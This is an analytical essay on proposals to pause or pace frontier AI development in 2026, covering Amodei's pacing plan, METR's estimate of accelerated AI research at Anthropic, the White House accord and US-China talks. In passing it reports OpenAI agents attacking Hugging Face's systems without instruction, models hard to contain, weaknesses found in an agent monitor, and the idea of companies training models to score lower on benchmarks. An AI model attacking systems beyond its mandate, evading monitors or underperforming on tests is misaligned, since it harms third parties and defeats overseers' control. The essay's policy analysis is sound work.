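A national ban reduces the danger from that country's own projects. Suppose American companies had a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and everyone else together had a 1% chance. An American ban that everyone in the country obeyed would at first cut the annual risk from 3% to 1%. If foreign companies then caught up and kept racing, the annual risk from abroad might rise to 3% and cancel the benefit.

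The gain is therefore mostly time. Earlier estimates of how long the American lead would last if development halted ranged from about six months to a year. The pause in S. 5493 could easily last longer, because a new department would have to hire scarce experts and write rules for a technology that Congress has barely regulated. Export controls would extend the lead somewhat by limiting rivals' access to chips. But, as critics say, a permanent ban in one country would eventually give the lead away unless other countries joined it.

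The direct benefit would be much smaller in Britain, because most of the largest training runs take place elsewhere. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could train its models in America. Sobel's bill makes sense mainly as a first step towards an agreement, and a British government could achieve most of that by proposing talks, without creating the bill's criminal offences.

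Whether an American ban would lead China to stop too depends on which game the two countries are playing. In an assurance game, each country prefers to stop if it is confident that the other has stopped. A law with long prison terms would be much better evidence of that than a speech, since Congress would have to repeal the law openly. If China instead believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate safely, an American ban would only make building it more attractive.

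Congress could avoid part of this risk by passing a ban that takes effect once China adopts an equivalent one and admits inspectors. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", and a conditional law would give American negotiators something definite to offer. It would also address the objection to one country pausing alone. But American companies could continue development until China agreed, and the sponsors of S. 5493 think these companies are already losing control of what they build.

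## September to December 2026: AI companies call for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said the industry should slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. In 2023 no leading company agreed to pause. Most of these executives now accept that a slower pace would be safer, so the main question between them is whether the other companies would keep to it.

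### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. One of his reasons for a slowdown is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He fears that this early form of recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

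Amodei's other reason is an incident that summer in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says less serious incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

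The figure of six to twelve months is a guess, though people can check it by September 2027. The incident is better evidence, because supporters of a pause could now point to agents that had behaved in ways their owner plainly did not want. In 2023 they mostly had to argue from what a machine might do, as Stuart Russell did with the coffee-fetching robot.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the claim about faster progress inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied internal records and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would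 not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The evidence that METR could publish uses an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR dated models that Anthropic never released by the day most employees gained access. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes other developers' models. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later rise look larger than it is.

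METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Much of AI's contribution was ordinary help. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. A twelvefold gain for each researcher could easily mean only a doubling for the company, because researchers still have to wait for chips and many experiments fail.

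I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether each generation of machines finds improvements faster than they get harder to find. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This makes an explosion more plausible than it looked a year earlier, but a single doubling, with people still mostly choosing the experiments, is far from one. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

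The figure also affects Anthropic's promises. Its safety policy requires it, under certain conditions, to delay a "highly capable" model, which includes any model able to double the pace of AI progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

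*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On METR's central figures, AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, so AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. The gap between 1.8 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so a duty that starts at exactly 2 depends heavily on the judgement of Anthropic, which does the measuring.

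### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world, and they had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn how to control later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models have the faults that researchers need to study, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

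This is a good answer to anyone who wanted the 2023 pause only for technical research, but the Future of Life Institute also wanted shared safety rules, outside auditors and new regulators. Governments can train inspectors and draft laws without a dangerous model, and starting in 2023 would have given them three more years to prepare.

Waiting also gave companies more to lose by slowing down. If a slowdown is useful only once models are powerful enough to study, it becomes useful just as the models become most valuable to their owners. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, in which the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

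Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. If models would reach a critical level in 12 months at the present speed, and METR is right that the speed of progress has doubled, returning to the earlier speed would delay that level by another 12 months, which is within the range Amodei hopes for. Companies would also have to give up most of what AI now adds to their research.

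### Three steps and who has agreed to them

| Step | What Amodei proposes | Who is committed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company with access like an employee's | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress | Nobody |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them | Nobody |

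The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Amodei regards this as the step that makes any promise about pace verifiable.

METR's stay at Anthropic, an early test of the idea, gave outsiders a much better view of models that the public had never seen. But in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

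The redactions are defensible, because publishing a recipe for faster AI would defeat the purpose of pacing. The other restrictions are more worrying. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the matter. A rival deciding whether to slow down would particularly want to know that split. METR also noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access to companies, a problem that a treaty inspector with a legal right of entry would not have.

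The second step is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A cartel could use the same agreement to keep prices high. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. The third step depends on verification, the hardest part of the 2025 draft treaty.

### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

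He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. Both provisions would make it harder for Anthropic to use the law to protect itself.

The speed limit is the most unusual of the five. It would presumably allow some automation of AI research, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw any system *able* to automate it. But a legislature would need a way to measure speed. If a law capped progress at 1.5 times a company's earlier rate, Anthropic would be well over the limit by METR's main estimate of 1.9 and well under it by METR's lowest alternative, 1.1. A court could hardly impose a fine on that evidence. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, and a company near the limit could train its models to score lower on the benchmarks.

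A law could instead restrict how companies use AI in research, as the British draft does. This avoids having to measure speed, but compliance is hard to check. Either approach first needs a definition of AI-driven self-improvement, and Lorica asks what should count. METR's findings suggest that the definition cannot include every use of AI that speeds up research, because it would then cover AI coding assistants.

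### Who agreed and who refused

Days before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI had said it would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that Altman then backed pacing. He said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". By 16 September OpenAI had matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators.

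That quick response supports Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and the others copy it to attract staff and customers. However, evaluators are fairly cheap, and the theory applies less clearly to practices that would make a company lose its place in the market.

Musk's approval is harder to interpret. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched his own AI company four months later.

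Zuckerberg, who is more optimistic about AI's future, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. ABC News reports that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Events at OpenAI are evidence against such confidence. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, executives there dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Amodei's admission about incidents at Anthropic makes it harder for Zuckerberg to dismiss this as one company's failure and no reason to slow Meta.

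The people asking for restraint here are not Luddites in the usual sense, since they build the technology and own large parts of the companies that sell it. It would be more plausible to accuse them of being what Marc Andreessen calls "Bootleggers", who support rules because they expect to profit from them.

### Is it an assurance game?

Amodei and Hassabis had said similar things before. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if they did not also have to compete with China. These sound like statements by players in an assurance game.

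But a player in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say the same. In the two-party example given earlier, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both build, whichever game they are playing, so both gain from an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, each side would rather break the agreement while the other keeps it, and get 4. Companies' calls for a joint slowdown therefore cannot show which game they are in. Only their conduct after the others have credibly slowed down could show that, and none of them has yet had the opportunity.

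A law makes the distinction matter less. In the same example, a penalty worth more than 1 would reduce a lone builder's payoff from 4 to less than 3, so holding back would become each side's best move whatever the other did. The executives' statements are therefore a better argument for binding rules than for trusting the companies to restrain themselves.

The number of companies makes a voluntary arrangement even harder. Five of the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Suppose holding back makes sense for one of them only if it is more than 50% sure that all four of the others will too. If each of the four is independently 80% likely to hold back, the chance that they all will is 41%. To reach 50%, each would have to be about 84% likely to hold back. One open refusal, such as Zuckerberg's, might be enough to make the others give up on restraint.

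Rivals also have different reasons to agree. Roussel and colleagues found cases in which the leader of a race prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to continue. Anthropic leads and Meta trails, which fits that pattern. Musk's company also trails, but he was in favour.

### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

President Trump responded by encouraging the companies to keep going and regulate themselves. On 29 September, the week after his speech to the United Nations about winning superintelligence, he gathered the heads of the largest companies at the White House to sign an accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it.

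Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu writes that the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

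Zuckerberg, who had refused a slowdown two weeks earlier, signed the accord and spoke at the meeting about the need for public confidence. He could sign because its commitments concern checking AI, not slowing it. The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Until that happens, it is voluntary, like the White House commitments of 2023, which companies kept unevenly.

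The title "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" is misleading. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", so the official American term now covers ordinary chatbots. A company that signs the accord has not necessarily accepted any rule about machines that surpass people. The new usage may also make a bill to ban superintelligence sound like a ban on all AI.

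China called the slowdown plan a "Cold War tactic". The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls that deny it the best chips, and says America can pace development without losing its lead. In 1946, Soviet officials objected to a similar plan, under which the United States would keep its bombs until controls were working. But if Chinese leaders think they could lose control of their own systems, a slower race would also benefit them, even if they remained in second place.

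Xi Jinping seems to take that danger more seriously than Trump does. During a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), which notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity.

The visit did produce some agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

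An incident channel could prevent a disaster even if neither country slows down. If a group of agents like OpenAI's attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might mistake the attack for an American operation, and a quick explanation could avert retaliation. Scher and colleagues imagine their treaty coming about in six stages. The second includes secure lines between officials, similar to this channel, and the fourth includes limits on training. Trump spoke to the United Nations and reached his agreement with Xi in the same week, so public talk of winning a race evidently does not rule out cooperation on accidents.

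### The critics

Many opponents say that an American slowdown would help China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills for that purpose, including one on chip security. His reply works if the delay is shorter than the American lead. In Gan's illustrative model, a leader that halted kept its lead for about a year, and one that only slowed down would keep it longer. The reply does not work for indefinite pacing without China, so Amodei's third step matters even though it is the least likely to happen soon.

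The reply is in tension with that third step. Tighter export controls allow the United States to go slowly for longer, but they also give China less reason to believe that the Americans want an agreement between equals.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei, who is proposing the rules, runs the leading company, Anthropic. If every company slowed by the same proportion, Anthropic would stay ahead. It had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public.

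Karpf's objection is a strong one against letting companies agree on limits among themselves. It is weaker against the legislation Amodei proposed two months later, which would put evaluators inside Anthropic, keep the company liable for harm and let states impose stricter rules. A law would also let legislators choose the limits. Karpf's suspicion is a good reason to have people outside the leading company write the details, especially the definition of speed, because that company knows best which definition would hurt its rivals most.

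Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, thinks the plan is too weak. He agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but he thinks that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if present trends continue, and that it would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly. Given that risk, he considers Anthropic's precautions "woefully inadequate" and thinks that encouraging other companies to match them does not make up for the way Anthropic speeds up the race by staying ahead in it.

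Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits would be enormous, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely. His case depends most on this claim about safety, which Mowshowitz complains he asserts without much argument. Mowshowitz has a point, since Amodei's own comparison with bacteria implies that useful research on controlling such systems has only recently become possible. The promise to stop also specifies no test, so, like OpenAI's promise to help a rival, it leaves the company to decide whether the condition has been met.

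Mowshowitz's position has a difficulty too, because it requires governments or companies to do much more than they have been willing to do so far. A weak measure that brings inspectors into the companies could make a stronger one possible later, but it could also persuade legislators that they have already dealt with the problem, as Sacks's reaction to the accord suggests.

A post on the online forum LessWrong on 30 November raised the worry that a pause would permanently end investment in AI. A one-year delay to all future profits would make a company worth about 9% less if investors discount those profits by 10% a year. The loss would be greater for a company that has borrowed to build data centres, because it must keep paying its lenders while its chips become outdated. But companies could go on selling their existing models, and a loss of that size would not normally make investors abandon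 a profitable industry. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed a model in late November.

The worry is more serious for a pause with no clear end, because investors cannot estimate the delay. Nuclear power did not grow to the size forecast in 1974, which is a discouraging precedent. Pacing largely avoids this problem, since new products keep appearing. People who want a permanent ban would not see the end of investment as a drawback.

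### What had changed by December

Anthropic had begun to keep the one promise that Amodei made on its behalf alone, as he reported in Part 2 that it was working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI had made the same promise, and there was already some evidence that it was needed. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI was using by July to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting the live system, but METR has not verified this.

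The accord still had no penalties to enforce its audits and board oversight. Neither American law nor any agreement among the companies limited the speed of AI development.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all spoken in favour of a slower pace, but their companies kept releasing models. Anthropic announced two versions of its strongest model on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November, as the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

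These releases did not break any promises. Amodei and Altman had both said that progress would still be fast, and a company could release a model after spending longer on it than it otherwise would have. But without an agreed measure of speed, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has slowed down or is going as fast as it can. Anthropic's delay of its next model later that month is the clearest sign of restraint so far, though no rival had publicly committed to doing the same.

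On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had found the stronger models hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

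Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse and some accidents, but it would not slow recursive self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor without leaving the company. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A rule that applied only to releases would not cover this internal use, but evaluators working inside the company could at least see which models its researchers are using.
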